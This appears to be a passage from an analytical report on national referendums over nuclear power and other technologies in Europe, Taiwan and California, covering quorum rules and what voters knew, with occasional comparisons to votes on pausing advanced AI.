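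The regional results fit this account fairly well. Vienna, a Socialist stronghold close to the plant, voted 55% in favour, and Lower Austria, where the plant stands, was also narrowly in favour. Opposition was heaviest in conservative western states hundreds of kilometres away, with 66% against in Tyrol and 84% in Vorarlberg. Party loyalty explains only part of this, since people in Vorarlberg had already spent years fighting a plant planned just across the Swiss border. Vorarlberg had 3% of Austria's registered voters, and without its votes the law would have passed with about 51%.

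Kreisky did not resign. The following May the Socialists won 51% of the vote, their best result ever. Many Austrians evidently rejected the reactor he backed but still wanted him as chancellor.

The result has held for 48 years. In December 1978 parliament unanimously passed a law that banned building nuclear power stations and starting up existing ones. Supporters of the Zwentendorf plant tried and failed to revive it in the early 1980s, and hardly anyone tried again after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. In 1999 parliament wrote the ban into constitutional law, which takes a two-thirds majority to change. Engineers have since used the plant for training, and its owner has put solar panels on the site.

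### Sweden: three ways to say "phase out"

Sweden's political parties had been fighting over nuclear power for years when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. After the accident, they agreed to let the public decide the issue in a referendum. The prime minister opposed nuclear power, but his coalition partners supported it. The referendum would be advisory, but every party in parliament promised to respect the result.

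In Sweden parliament decides the wording of a referendum, and here the parties wrote an option each, or shared one. Voters chose among three on 23 March 1980, and turnout was 75.7%:

| Option | Content | Main backers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phase out nuclear power as the economy allows | Moderates | 18.9% |
| 2 | The same, with state or municipal ownership of major power plants | Social Democrats, People's Party | 39.1% |
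| 3 | Phase out nuclear power within ten years | Centre Party, Communists, Christian Democrats | 38.7% |

The other 3.3% cast blank ballots. All three options ended in a phase-out, so people who wanted to keep nuclear power had no option to vote for. But Sweden had only six reactors running at the time, with four more complete and two under construction. The first two options allowed the country to use all twelve, doubling the number in operation, before it began to close any.

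Options 1 and 2 were nearly identical. The Moderates, a conservative party, could not accept public ownership, so they put forward a version without it. This split the vote for a slower phase-out. Option 2 beat option 3, the ten-year phase-out, by only 0.4 percentage points, although options 1 and 2 together won 58%. If a few more option 2 voters had chosen the version without public ownership, option 3 would have come first with less than 39% of the vote. Parliament would then have had to choose between the option with the most votes and the slower phase-out that most voters probably preferred.

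Swedish politicians have read the result both as a 97% vote to give up nuclear power and as a 58% vote to carry on with it. Neither of the slower phase-out options on the ballot included a closing date. Parliament later set the 2010 deadline, the best-known result of the referendum, by reasoning that reactors should close at the end of their working lives and that the last two would reach that point in 2010.

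Sweden missed its 2010 deadline for closing its last reactor. By 1985 all twelve reactors were running. After Chernobyl, parliament decided to close two of them in the mid-1990s, but it dropped the plan in 1991. The government forced the closure of the two reactors at Barsebäck, across the water from Copenhagen, in 1999 and 2005. In 2010, parliament voted to allow new reactors as replacements for old ones. Owners closed four more between 2015 and 2020, mainly because the reactors were losing money, which left six in operation, the same number as on the day of the referendum. Sweden removed its legal cap on the number of reactors at the start of 2024.

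It is hard to say whether politicians defied the voters, because a majority had chosen to end nuclear power when the economy allowed, and a government can always argue that this condition has not yet been met.

### Italy: narrow questions and broad verdicts

Italian voters can use a referendum to repeal all or part of an existing law, but not to pass a new one. Campaigners can call a vote by collecting 500,000 signatures. A "yes" vote is a vote for repeal, and the result is binding if at least half the electorate takes part. Opponents of nuclear power therefore had to find existing provisions whose repeal would hurt the industry.

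In November 1987, about eighteen months after Chernobyl, they put forward three, all with a turnout of 65%:

- 80.6% voted to end the power of a committee of ministers to choose sites for nuclear plants when regional governments had failed to do so in time.
- 79.7% voted to end payments to municipalities that hosted nuclear or coal plants.
- 71.9% voted to stop ENEL, the state electricity company, from taking part in nuclear plants abroad.

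None of the Italian referendum questions proposed a ban on nuclear power. An Italian who wanted more reactors could reasonably have voted yes to the first question because regions should choose their own sites. Some commentators thought the questions too technical for most voters, and about one ballot in eight was blank or invalid, compared with one in 43 in Austria. But nearly everyone treated the vote as a verdict on nuclear power, including the government, which started shutting the industry down. Work stopped on a nearly complete plant at Montalto di Castro, and the last two operating stations closed in 1990.

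The politicians probably judged the public mood correctly. The objection is that voters had decided only three minor points of law, and the government inferred from this that they wanted every plant in the country closed. As a result, nobody ever had to state that proposal or what it would cost.

Silvio Berlusconi's government passed a law in 2009 to bring nuclear power back. Opponents began collecting signatures against it in the spring of 2010, almost a year before the Fukushima accident in March 2011. Weeks before the vote, the government suspended its nuclear programme. Berlusconi said openly that he wanted to avoid a decision while people were frightened and to try again in a year or two. Italy's highest appeal court allowed the referendum to go ahead by applying the question to the amended law. Berlusconi announced that he would not vote, which many people took as a hint that supporters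 should stay at home to keep turnout below half.

About 55% of the electorate voted that June, and 94% of them chose repeal. The margin was so wide partly because of the boycott, since many people who favoured nuclear power did not vote. Votes for repeal came from just under 51% of everyone on the electoral roll, which is still a majority.

### Italian law in 2026

Italy's parliament has reversed the result again. The lower house passed a new nuclear law on 4 June 2026 by 155 votes to 86, and the Senate gave final approval on 23 September by 81 to 51. According to Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026), the law sets out principles and gives the government twelve months to write detailed rules on licences, safety, waste and site selection. It does not authorise any power station or name a site. The government expects the first plants in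 2033 or 2034 at the earliest.

In November Italy's environment and energy minister, Gilberto Pichetto Fratin, promised draft rules by the end of the year (Radiocor, *Nucleare*), although the legal deadline is October 2027. On 26 November he said he expected the ministry's part to be ready in about ten days (AostaCronaca, *Pichetto “Presto i decreti attuativi sul nucleare, sul gas Italia al sicuro”*, 2026).

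Italy's new law provides compensation for areas that host nuclear plants. In 1987, nearly 80% of voters chose to abolish similar payments. Few people seem to object now, which suggests that the 1987 vote was never about the payments. The ban on Enel's involvement in foreign reactors lost force earlier, and the company bought stakes in nuclear plants in Slovakia and Spain in the 2000s.

Parliament can do this because the Italian constitution protects a repeal only for a time. Voters repealed rules on local public services in the same round of referendums as the nuclear vote. A law revived those rules about two months later, and the Constitutional Court struck it down in 2012. The court reasoned that parliament may not restore what voters have removed unless political conditions or the facts have changed. Fifteen years and three general elections after the nuclear vote, that test is easy to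 pass. Giornale di Brescia's *Perché il nucleare può tornare dopo due referendum che hanno detto «no»* also concludes that the new law does not breach the constitution, but notes that the earlier votes still carry weight. In Brescia, more than 91% voted against the nuclear programme in 2011.

A third referendum is possible. Alfonso Pecoraro Scanio, a former environment minister and Green leader, called for one on the anniversary of the 2011 vote (Italpress, *Pecoraro Scanio "A 15 anni dalla vittoria nuovo referendum contro nucleare"*, 2026). Pichetto Fratin had already said that he was not afraid of one and that the government would explain to people why they had nothing to fear (Sky TG24, *Pichetto Fratin*, 2026).

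### Switzerland: the voters review their own ban

The Swiss government and parliament decided to give up nuclear power two months after Fukushima, but the public did not vote on it until May 2017. About 58% of voters then approved a new energy law, though fewer than half of the electorate took part. The law banned new nuclear plants but let existing ones run for as long as they are safe. It also promoted renewable energy and lower consumption. Like each of the two visions in the Pro-Human poll, the law was a package, so voters could not approve the renewable energy measures without the ban. Four reactors still produce about a third of the country's electricity.

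The attempt to undo the ban began with "Stop the Blackout", a popular initiative, which is a constitutional amendment that citizens propose by collecting signatures. The government responded with a counter-proposal to lift the ban by ordinary law, and Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament reopens door to nuclear power* (2026) reported parliament's approval on 18 June. In Switzerland, opponents of an ordinary law can force a referendum on it by collecting 50,000 signatures. The deadline was 8 October, according to World Nuclear News' *Swiss citizens may get to vote on construction of new reactors* (2026). The opponents' own statement, Nein zu neuen AKW's *Abstimmung am 28. Februar 2027* (2026), reports that they handed in 131,793 signatures.

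The vote will take place on 28 February 2027. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power in February 2027* lists the right-wing People's Party, the centre-right Radical-Liberals and business representatives on one side, and the Greens, Social Democrats, Liberal Greens and some members of the Centre party on the other. A yes vote in 2027 will be for lifting the ban that a yes vote supported in 2017.

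The yes campaign, which includes the main electricity companies, argues that lifting the ban would only allow Switzerland to consider a new plant if it needs one. The no campaign replies that a plant would cost between 10 and 40 billion francs, that the public would end up paying, and that it would produce no electricity for at least twenty years. It quotes the head of production at BKW, one of the utilities in the yes campaign, who said that new reactors in Switzerland are not realistic under present conditions. BKW can consistently want permission to build reactors without planning to build any, but this means that a yes vote may have no visible effect for a long time.

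An online poll in September 2024 found 53% in favour of lifting the ban. The poll took place more than two years before the vote and well before the campaign, so it is a weak predictor of the outcome.

### Can a referendum stop a technology?

Austria is the best evidence that a national vote can stop a nuclear plant. The Zwentendorf plant was complete, the money was spent, and the government and a parliamentary majority wanted to switch it on. Without the referendum, it would almost certainly have run. A vote held before construction would be weaker evidence, because many planned reactors go unbuilt for reasons unrelated to voters.

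Italy is weaker evidence that referendums change nuclear policy than it first appears. The 1987 vote ended a working industry within three years, but an Italian government might well have retreated from nuclear power after Chernobyl anyway. Reactor orders nearly stopped across much of the West in the 1980s without any referendum, and Germany later closed all its plants through ordinary legislation. The 2011 vote probably did stop Berlusconi from resuming the programme, as he intended to do once public concern had faded, but it is unclear whether Italy would have finished a reactor.

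In Switzerland, the government and parliament had turned against new plants six years before voters confirmed the decision. The referendum added a legal obstacle to new plants that parliament cannot remove if enough voters object. In Sweden, the vote did not stop any reactors for nineteen years, and it may have helped the industry by giving twelve reactors a democratic mandate.

Each successful ban applied to a specific plant or type of plant, and the government accepted the result and could enforce it. The Swedish options left the timing to later parliaments, which delayed the phase-out. A ballot that told a government to stop AI development "as soon as is economically feasible" would probably lead to similar delays.

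Even a successful national ban applies only inside the country. Italy has become one of Europe's largest consumers of nuclear electricity from neighbouring countries (ABC News, *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy*, 2026). Italians avoided having reactors near their own towns, which may be all that many of them wanted, but they kept using nuclear power, and a serious accident in France could still affect them. If a country banned the training of frontier models, imports would be even easier, because its residents could use foreign models over the internet. The ban would also not protect them from the worst risks of a superintelligence built abroad.

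### Do the votes only record the mood after an accident?

Supporters of nuclear power often say that the public voted in a panic. The dates give the claim some support:

| Vote | Last major reactor accident | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, November 1978 | No recent one | 50.5% against starting the plant |
| Sweden, March 1980 | Three Mile Island, 12 months earlier | 58% for the two slower phase-outs |
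| Italy, November 1987 | Chernobyl, 18 months earlier | 72–81% against the nuclear industry on three questions |
| Italy, June 2011 | Fukushima, 3 months earlier | 94% against new plants |
| Switzerland, May 2017 | Fukushima, 6 years earlier | 58% for a law banning new plants |

Both of Italy's landslide votes came soon after nuclear disasters. Austria's referendum, which had the strongest effect of all these votes, took place nearly five months before Three Mile Island, so the accident could not have influenced it. Sweden voted a year after Three Mile Island, which had prompted its referendum, and a majority still chose to bring more reactors into service. The Swiss vote of 2017 came six years after Fukushima.

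Other Swiss votes suggest that voters can distinguish carefully between proposals. In 1990, four years after Chernobyl, the Swiss approved a ten-year halt to new plants and on the same day rejected a complete exit. In 2003, with no recent accident, they rejected both an exit and an extension of the halt. In November 2016 they rejected a plan to close the existing reactors after 45 years of operation, although voters in a panic about reactors would have wanted those shut first. Six months later they accepted the ban on new ones.

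So accidents seem to matter a good deal for when a country votes and how lopsided the result is, and less for which side wins. Five votes in four countries are too few to establish much more, or to separate the effect of an accident from other influences. In 2011, for example, Italians also voted on water charges and on a law that let Berlusconi avoid appearing in court, so people who turned out to oppose him could have voted against nuclear power for the same reason.

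Voters may also have good reason to take an accident into account. Fukushima showed how reactors can fail in a rich country with experienced engineers, so it was reasonable to raise one's estimate of the risk afterwards. But everyone received the same evidence at once, through the same alarming pictures, so the 25 million votes for repeal were not independent judgments about safety.

Italian opposition to nuclear power may have faded, as it should have if it was only a passing mood. ABC News cites a poll from June 2026 in which about 55% of Italians supported "next-generation" nuclear plants, with the strongest support among people too young to remember Chernobyl. Opposition has fallen less than the drop from 94% to under half suggests, because the 94% counted only people who voted. The pollsters also asked about a newer kind of reactor, which companies have yet to prove commercially at scale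 in Europe and from which people may expect too much.

### Is it good that voters or parliaments can change their minds?

The decisions in Sweden, Italy and Switzerland have all been challenged, but Austria's has not. There is a case for treating these challenges as a merit, although campaigners usually treat them as a failure.

The facts change after a vote. Italy's present government justifies the return to nuclear power by pointing to climate targets, rising demand for electricity and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Italians could not have weighed these in 1987, whether or not reactors are the best answer to any of them. The electorate changes too. No Italian under about 57 was old enough to vote in 1987, and none under about 33 was old enough in 2011. A permanent result would let the adults of one year bind everyone after them. Being able to vote again is also useful if the information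 in circulation was misleading the first time.

However, a power station needs stable rules for decades. If a new plant would take twenty years to produce any electricity, as the Swiss no campaign says, Switzerland could ban, permit and again ban new plants before one started operating. Investors know this, and the possibility of another vote may be enough to keep them away. The country would then have neither reactors nor a settled plan to do without them. A ban takes effect at once, but lifting it does not bring back the engineers and suppliers or, in Italy, the half-built plant at Montalto di Castro.

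Repeated votes also favour the side that can afford to keep campaigning. An industry with a great deal at stake can lose three referendums and pay for a fourth, while volunteers who collected signatures once may not manage it again. That side also has the advantage in parliament, where a single favourable majority can undo a popular vote.

It matters whether voters or parliament reverse the result of a referendum. The Italian parliament restored nuclear power after two popular votes against it and did not ask the voters, although they may yet force a referendum. In Switzerland, opponents of repeal needed only to collect signatures to bring the question back to the electorate that had approved the ban. Whatever the result in February, the losing side will find it harder to complain that politicians overruled the people. Sweden is the worst case in this respect, because the ballot was so vague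 that nobody can say for certain whether parliament reversed the voters' decision or carried it out.

The value of being able to reverse a ban also depends on the harm done while it lasts. A government can lift a ban on nuclear power but cannot undo a meltdown, yet the alternative to a reactor may also do permanent harm. Austria built a coal-fired power station at Dürnrohr, a few kilometres from Zwentendorf, and the pollution it produced cannot be undone. During a long ban on AI, people could die of diseases that a more capable system might have cured. But superintelligence also poses a larger risk than any reactor. A government could lift a pause on it at any time, but if a superintelligence escaped human control, voters might have no chance to reverse their decision.

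In 1990, Swiss voters approved a ten-year halt on new nuclear plants that would lapse unless voters renewed it. They declined to renew it in 2003. A time limit makes reversal predictable and avoids arguments about whether circumstances have changed enough. Unlike the Statement on Superintelligence, it also favours the technology by default, since building becomes legal again if nobody acts.

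## Taiwan's nuclear votes and the effect of turnout thresholds

Italy's 2011 vote against nuclear power was binding because slightly more than half the electorate took part. Italy uses a participation quorum, which means the result counts only if a set share of the electorate votes. Facebook set a participation quorum of 30% for its user votes in 2009. Under an approval quorum, a proposal passes only if the yes votes reach a set share of the electorate. The two rules give a proposal's opponents very different reasons to vote. Taiwan has used both rules, but the four national votes it has held on nuclear power since 2018 were all under an approval quorum. One of those proposals failed although 74% of voters supported it.

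### Four votes in eight years

The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which has held Taiwan's presidency since 2016, aimed to close every reactor on the island by 2025 and called the policy "nuclear-free homeland". The Kuomintang (KMT), the main opposition party, has long favoured nuclear power. The yes and no percentages in the table are shares of valid votes.

| Date | Question | Same day as an election? | Turnout | Yes | No | Outcome |
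|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2018 | Repeal the legal clause that ended nuclear power by 2025 | Yes, local elections | 54.8% | 5,895,560 (59.5%) | 4,014,215 (40.5%) | Passed |
| 18 December 2021 | Start up the mothballed Fourth Nuclear Power Plant | No | 41.1% | 3,804,755 (47.2%) | 4,262,451 (52.8%) | Failed |
| 23 August 2025 | Keep the Maanshan plant running if the regulator finds it safe | No, apart from recall votes in a few districts | 29.5% | 4,341,432 (74.2%) | 1,511,693 (25.8%) | Failed, too few yes votes |
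| 28 November 2026 | Use nuclear power to revitalise the economy and abolish the "nuclear-free homeland" policy | Yes, local elections | 62.8% | 7,434,677 (62.0%) | 4,557,768 (38.0%) | Passed |

The 2025 figures come from the Central Election Commission's official table, *114年全國性公民投票案第21案投開票結果表* (2025). The commission confirmed the 2026 result on 4 December, according to 三立新聞網's *審議廢「非核家園」結果！中選會正式宣告通過* (2026).

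A Taiwanese proposal passes if the yes votes outnumber the no votes and also reach a quarter of the electorate. In August 2025 the yes side needed 5,000,523 votes to reach that threshold and fell 659,091 short. In a vote fifteen months later, the yes side gained 3.1 million votes and the no side gained 3.0 million. This reduced the yes side's share from 74% to 62% but raised its total well above the threshold.

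The difference in turnout explains the different results, at least arithmetically. With the 2025 turnout and the 2026 split, only 17.5% of the electorate would have voted yes, and the 2026 proposal would have failed. With the 2025 split, a turnout of 34% would have been enough to pass the 2025 proposal.

The local elections may not explain the whole increase, because the two votes also differed in other ways. The 2025 question was about one plant, which had closed three months earlier, and it included a safety condition. The 2026 question was about national policy and included a promise of economic benefits. By then Taiwan had gone more than a year without nuclear power, AI and chip factories were using more electricity, and President Lai Ching-te of the DPP had said he was not ruling out any source of energy. The totals do not show how many of the additional yes voters came to elect a mayor,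 how many had changed their minds and how many preferred the new question.

The wording probably helped too. 劉 (2026), in *核電公投通過 廢核平台：公投不是空白授權 核安與核廢紅線不容退讓*, reported an anti-nuclear coalition's complaint that people could not see how using nuclear power, helping the economy and abolishing a policy were connected. The coalition also said that many voters learned of the referendum only when the official bulletin arrived. The Central Election Commission's *Referendum Act* (2018) requires a question to be "concise, clear, and objectively neutral". But the act exempts policy questions put by the legislature from the article containing that rule, and the KMT had put this one through the legislature by 59 votes to 51.

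### Moving referendums off election day and back

Early in 2018 Taiwan made referendums much easier to call and to win. The law also required a referendum to share a day with any national election held in the same period. Ten questions reached the ballot that November, and voting and counting ran late. The Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, found in its inquiry report (*調查意見*) that the election commission had received 38 proposals and that the shared date had hampered its preparations. Seven of the ten questions passed, several of them against DPP policy.

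In 2019 the DPP, which then had a majority in the legislature, moved referendums to the fourth Saturday of August in every second year, starting in 2021. The confusion of 2018 was a fair reason for the change, but the change also suited the DPP as the governing party, because most referendum questions challenge government policy. Supporters of a question would now have to bring about five million people to the polls on a day with no election.

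The pandemic delayed the first separate vote to December 2021. All four questions challenged the government's policies, and all four failed (Su, Shih and colleagues, *Voters say ‘no’ to all four referendum questions*). The no votes outnumbered the yes votes each time, so the quorum did not decide any of the results. One question, a KMT proposal to hold referendums alongside elections again, failed by 51% to 49% (Taipei Times, 2021).

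Four years after voters rejected the change, the legislature returned referendums to national election days. The KMT and the smaller Taiwan People's Party, which by then had a combined majority, passed the change on 21 November 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *Legislature approves return of referendums on national election days* (2025). Their stated reason, in the text of 立法院's *公民投票法* (2025), was that separate dates seriously obstructed the public's direct rights. Under the new rule, a referendum takes place three to six months after the commission announces it, and on election day if a nationwide election falls within that period.

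The KMT benefited within a year. The commission announced the nuclear question on 28 August 2026, exactly three months before the local elections. If it had announced the question a week later, the referendum would have had to take place on a different day from the elections.

The DPP also saw the advantage of a shared date in 2022, when it wanted to lower the voting age in elections from 20 to 18. This required a constitutional amendment, which needed yes votes from more than half the electorate. *DPP official defends holding concurrent votes* (Lee, Lin and Madjar, 2022) reports that a party official argued for holding the vote with the local elections because of the high threshold. The two were held together, but the amendment still failed. It received 5,647,102 votes in favour and 5,016,427 against, well short of the 9,619,697 it needed (Taipei Times, 2022). Turnout was 59%, so about 85%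 of those who voted would have had to vote yes.

### How the two quorums work

Let *y* be the share of the whole electorate that votes yes and *n* the share that votes no. Ignoring spoiled ballots, turnout is *y* + *n*. With a participation quorum *q*, a proposal passes if

*y* > *n* and *y* + *n* ≥ *q*.

With an approval quorum *a*, it passes if

*y* > *n* and *y* ≥ *a*.

The no votes appear in the second condition of the participation quorum, on the same side as the yes votes. Someone who votes no therefore makes it harder for the proposal to win a majority but easier for it to reach the quorum. Take an electorate of 100 people in which 40 support a proposal, 20 oppose it and the rest never vote:

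| Rule | Opponents vote | Opponents stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| 50% participation quorum | Passes 40–20, turnout 60% | Fails, turnout 40% |
| 25% approval quorum | Passes 40–20 | Passes 40–0 |

Under the participation quorum, the 20 opponents lose if they vote and win if they don't. This strategic abstention is an example of the no-show paradox from voting theory. Abstaining works whenever the supporters are too few to reach the quorum by themselves, while voting no works only if the opponents outnumber the supporters. Opponents who expect to be in the minority therefore do best to stay at home if they also expect fewer yes votes than the quorum. They benefit from everyone who is ill, busy or indifferent, because the rule in effect counts these people as opponents.

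A boycott carries some risk. If 10 of the 20 opponents vote anyway, their votes raise turnout to 50% and the proposal passes by 40 to 10. A boycott also fails if supporters can reach the quorum alone, as they narrowly did in Italy in 2011. A proposal is safe from boycotts only if *y* is at least *q*, so a 50% participation quorum in effect becomes a 50% approval quorum, twice as high as Taiwan's.

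A boycott also makes voting less private. Nearly everyone who turns up supports the proposal, so neighbours, employers or party officials can guess how people voted by watching who enters the polling station.

An approval quorum removes the paradox, because a no vote can never help a proposal to pass. Opponents may still not bother to vote if they expect the yes side to miss the quorum, but they gain nothing by abstaining. Low turnout still matters, though. The yes side needs a majority and also needs *a* divided by the turnout:

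| Turnout | Share of votes needed under a 25% approval quorum |
|---|---|
| 30% | 83% |
| 40% | 62.5% |
| 50% or more | A simple majority |

A Taiwanese referendum held on a Saturday in August, when turnout is low, may therefore need a majority of more than four to one to pass, while the same question on election day needs only a simple majority. The parties fought over referendum dates for this reason.

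### Boycotts in Taiwan, and two failed votes in Europe

Taiwan's original referendum law, from 2003, required 50% turnout for a referendum to pass. In March 2008, on the same day as a presidential election, voters were asked two questions about joining the United Nations, one from each main party. The election organisation IFES records 94% in favour of the first and 87% in favour of the second. Both failed because only about 36% of the electorate took part in each referendum, although about 76% voted for a president that day.

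Taiwanese voters receive a separate ballot paper for each vote and can decline any of them. The KMT had urged its supporters to refuse the DPP's question on the United Nations. More than a third of the electorate voted for a president but not on the United Nations. Apathy or bad weather can hardly explain this, because these voters were already at a polling station. Holding a referendum on election day mostly prevents accidental abstention, and voters can still boycott it to defeat a participation quorum.

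The same tactic could have defeated the nuclear question in 2026 if the old rule had still applied. No voters made up 22.8% of the electorate. If all of them had refused the ballot, turnout would have fallen from 62.8% to 40.0% and the proposal would have failed, although yes votes outnumbered no votes by nearly three million.

In October 2008, Lithuanians voted on whether to keep the Ignalina nuclear plant running until a new one was ready. Lithuania had promised to close the plant as a condition of joining the European Union. Accounts of the legal threshold differ because the country had two types of referendum. Both required more than half of registered voters to take part, and a binding referendum also needed yes votes from a third of registered voters. The Ignalina vote was advisory, so only the turnout requirement applied. Yes votes came from 42.9% of registered voters, which would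 have met the one-third requirement.

Lithuania's vote was 1,156,738 to 108,798, or 91.4% in favour, but the proposal failed because turnout was 48.43%. If another 42,221 people had voted no, it would have passed by about a million votes. A boycott probably did not cause the low turnout, since turnout in the parliamentary election on the same day was almost identical, so few people can have voted in the election and refused the referendum. Lithuania closed the plant at the end of 2009, and would probably have done so even if the proposal had passed, because an advisory vote could not release it from a treaty.

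Bulgaria's referendum in January 2013 missed its quorum by much more. The opposition Socialists had collected over 500,000 signatures for a vote on finishing the Belene nuclear plant, which the government had cancelled because of its cost. The governing party insisted on removing the name "Belene", so the ballot asked only about building a new nuclear plant. About 61% voted yes, but turnout was 20.2%, and a binding result required about 60%. Because turnout exceeded 20%, parliament had to consider the question, and a month later it confirmed the cancellation. This was not a simple boycott either, since the prime minister had urged people to vote no, but opponents could safely stay home because the quorum was so high and there was no election on the same day.

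Applying both rules to the same totals shows where the choice of quorum would matter:

| Vote | Yes, share of valid votes | Yes, share of electorate | 50% participation quorum | 25% approval quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, March 2008 (first question) | 94.0% | 31.9% | Fails | Passes |
| Lithuania, 2008 | 91.4% | 42.9% | Fails | Passes |
| Bulgaria, 2013 | 61.5% | 12.3% | Fails | Fails |
| Taiwan, 2018 | 59.5% | 29.8% | Passes | Passes |
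| Taiwan, August 2025 | 74.2% | 21.7% | Fails | Fails |
| Taiwan, November 2026 | 62.0% | 37.2% | Passes | Passes |

People would have behaved differently under another rule, so these are not predictions. In Taiwan in 2008, for example, an approval quorum would have given the boycotters a reason to vote no.

Opponents appear to have been about as likely as supporters to vote in August 2025, although the number of no votes had fallen to 1.5 million from 4.3 million in 2021. In a poll taken early that month using the referendum's own wording, 66% agreed with the proposal and 22% disagreed. Applied to the whole electorate, that is about 13.3 million supporters and 4.4 million opponents, so roughly a third of each group voted. General fatigue is a more likely explanation for the low turnout than strategy, since President Lai had asked opponents to turn out and vote no, and many districts had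 held votes on recalling their legislators only a month earlier. The proposal would have failed even if nobody had voted no, because there were too few yes votes to meet the threshold.

### What the government did after each vote

The 2018 vote repealed the clause of the Electricity Act that set a 2025 deadline for ending nuclear power, so it took effect without any further decision. But in January 2019, two months after 59% of voters had sided with nuclear power, the economics minister, Shen Jong-chin, ruled out extending or restarting any nuclear plant, citing "subjective and objective conditions" and "strong public objection", according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026). The vote had left the licensing rules unchanged, so the reactors went on closing as their 40-year licences expired, and the last one stopped in May 2025.

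After the 2021 vote the Fourth Nuclear Power Plant stayed mothballed, as a majority had wanted.

The 2025 proposal failed, but the government then began to carry out much of it. In November 2025 the economics ministry accepted an assessment that two closed plants, Maanshan and Kuosheng, could run again, according to 愛傳媒's *【九合一選舉】743萬票挺廢非核家園！彭博：台灣核能政策大轉向 核二、三重啟進度曝光* (2026). In March 2026 the state power company, Taipower, applied to restart Maanshan. World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026) reported that the nuclear regulator finished reviewing the plan in September, two months before the next referendum. Taipower still has to complete safety inspections and submit another report. The minister thinks the plant could run again as early as 2028.

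This was legal because a failed referendum in Taiwan does not prohibit the government from doing what was proposed, but only leaves it with no duty to do so. The legislature had already changed the law in May 2025 to let plants renew their licences for 20 years, and that change did not depend on the referendum. Lai also acknowledged after the vote that people wanted more varied sources of energy, so the 74% may have had some influence even without legal force. Comparing only the official outcomes would be misleading, because the reactors closed despite a successful pro-nuclear vote in 2018, and work on reopening them continued after the 2025 vote failed. The wishes of the parties in power seem to have mattered more than whether the proposals passed.

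The 2026 vote formally requires more of the government. 林 (2026), in *核電公投通過後呢？*, explains that the authorities must now take the steps needed to carry out the policy and may not reverse it for two years. But the question did not name a plant or a date. Because it concerned a policy rather than a law, the goal of a nuclear-free homeland also remains in Taiwan's Basic Environment Act until the legislature removes it.

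The cabinet said it respected the result and repeated its three conditions for any restart: safety, a solution for nuclear waste and social consensus. The DPP's chief whip, Chuang Jui-hsiung, accepted that the referendum had supplied the consensus (李, 2026, *廢除非核家園公投過關 民進黨團：尊重結果、籲回歸科學與核安審查*). Another DPP legislator, Chen Pei-yu, asked why the opposition had not used its majority to delete the nuclear-free goal from the law. Wei-hao Huang, a political scientist quoted in AsiaOne's *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy* (2026), thought the KMT wanted the issue on the ballot to bring its voters out for the local elections, which would mean each vote was intended partly to raise turnout in the other.

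### Are quorums worth having?

The case for a quorum is that a small, motivated group should not decide for everyone. Without one, 12% of Bulgaria's electorate would have committed the country to a plant costing billions of euros. The case is stronger when few people know about the vote.

The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, recommends against both participation and approval quorums. It objects that a participation quorum counts people who abstain as opponents. An approval quorum can defeat a proposal that most voters supported, which is politically awkward, as in Taiwan in 2025. Holding referendums on election day is a milder safeguard against very low turnout, but it brings in people who came to vote in the election. In Taiwan, about 4.5% of ballots were invalid in 2026, compared with 0.9% in 2025, perhaps because more voters had no opinion on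 the question or did not understand it.

Like a supermajority rule, any quorum favours the policy already in force. An approval quorum would be a sensible way to define the "strong public buy-in" that the Statement on Superintelligence requires before a ban is lifted, because a narrow majority on a low turnout is not strong support. A participation quorum would work badly, because supporters of the ban could keep it in place by boycotting the vote.

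## What voters knew: California's 2012 food-label vote and South Korea's 2017 reactor panel

A quorum stops a few people from deciding for everyone, but it does not make voters better informed. Few voters will study a technical question on their own, because one vote is unlikely to change the result (this is called rational ignorance). A lot therefore depends on the information they get without looking for it. In California in 2012, voters deciding on a food-label law got much of their information from television advertisements. In South Korea in 2017, a randomly chosen panel studied two partly built reactors for a month before giving its opinion.

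### California: a two-to-one lead disappears

Proposition 37 was a ballot initiative, a measure that citizens put to a vote by collecting signatures. According to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 37, Mandatory Labeling of Genetically Engineered Food Initiative (2012)*, a yes vote supported mandatory labels on genetically modified food and a ban on calling such food "natural". The measure would also have let consumers sue manufacturers over mislabelling. It exempted restaurant meals, alcohol and meat from animals that had eaten genetically modified feed.

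Food Safety News' *GM Food Labeling in California Goes Down in Defeat* (2012) reported early support of more than two to one. A September poll by the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times found 61% in favour and 25% against. By late October the same pollsters found 44% in favour and 42% against. On 6 November the measure lost by 51.4% to 48.6%, or about 354,000 votes out of 12.5 million.

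Opponents of the label raised at least $45 million and supporters about $8 million, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Genetically Modified* (2012). *Genetically Modified* lists Monsanto, PepsiCo, Coca-Cola, Kraft and Kellogg among the No campaign's main funders. The totals come to about $7 per no vote and $1.30 per yes vote. The Yes campaign also had commercial backers, including the organic food industry, whose products would not have needed the label.

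The Yes campaign argued that people have a right to know what they eat. It added that 61 countries already required labels, as IVN's *Prop 37 Regulating GMO Labeling Likely to Fail* recounts. The No campaign mostly attacked the measure's drafting and cost rather than that principle. It ridiculed a law that would put labels on dog food containing meat but not on steak, and it warned of frivolous lawsuits. Citing a study it had commissioned, it also said that an average family's food bill would rise by up to $400 a year. One of its advertisements presented Henry Miller, a critic of the measure, as a doctor at Stanford University. Miller actually worked at the Hoover Institution, a think tank on the Stanford campus, and the campaign changed the advertisement after the university objected.

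### Did the advertising decide it?

The Los Angeles Times' *California's Prop. 37 food labeling initiative trailing badly* describes support as falling steadily over five weeks under a barrage of negative television advertisements. Stacy Malkan, an organiser for the Yes side, told WGBH's *California rejects labeling of genetically modified food; supporters vow to fight on* (2012) that "we couldn't get up on the air". The timing is consistent with the advertisements causing the fall, but most of the state's large newspapers also came out against the measure in those weeks. Support for ballot initiatives also tends to shrink as a vote approaches, because people hear the objections for the first time and those in doubt often vote no, which leaves the law as it is.

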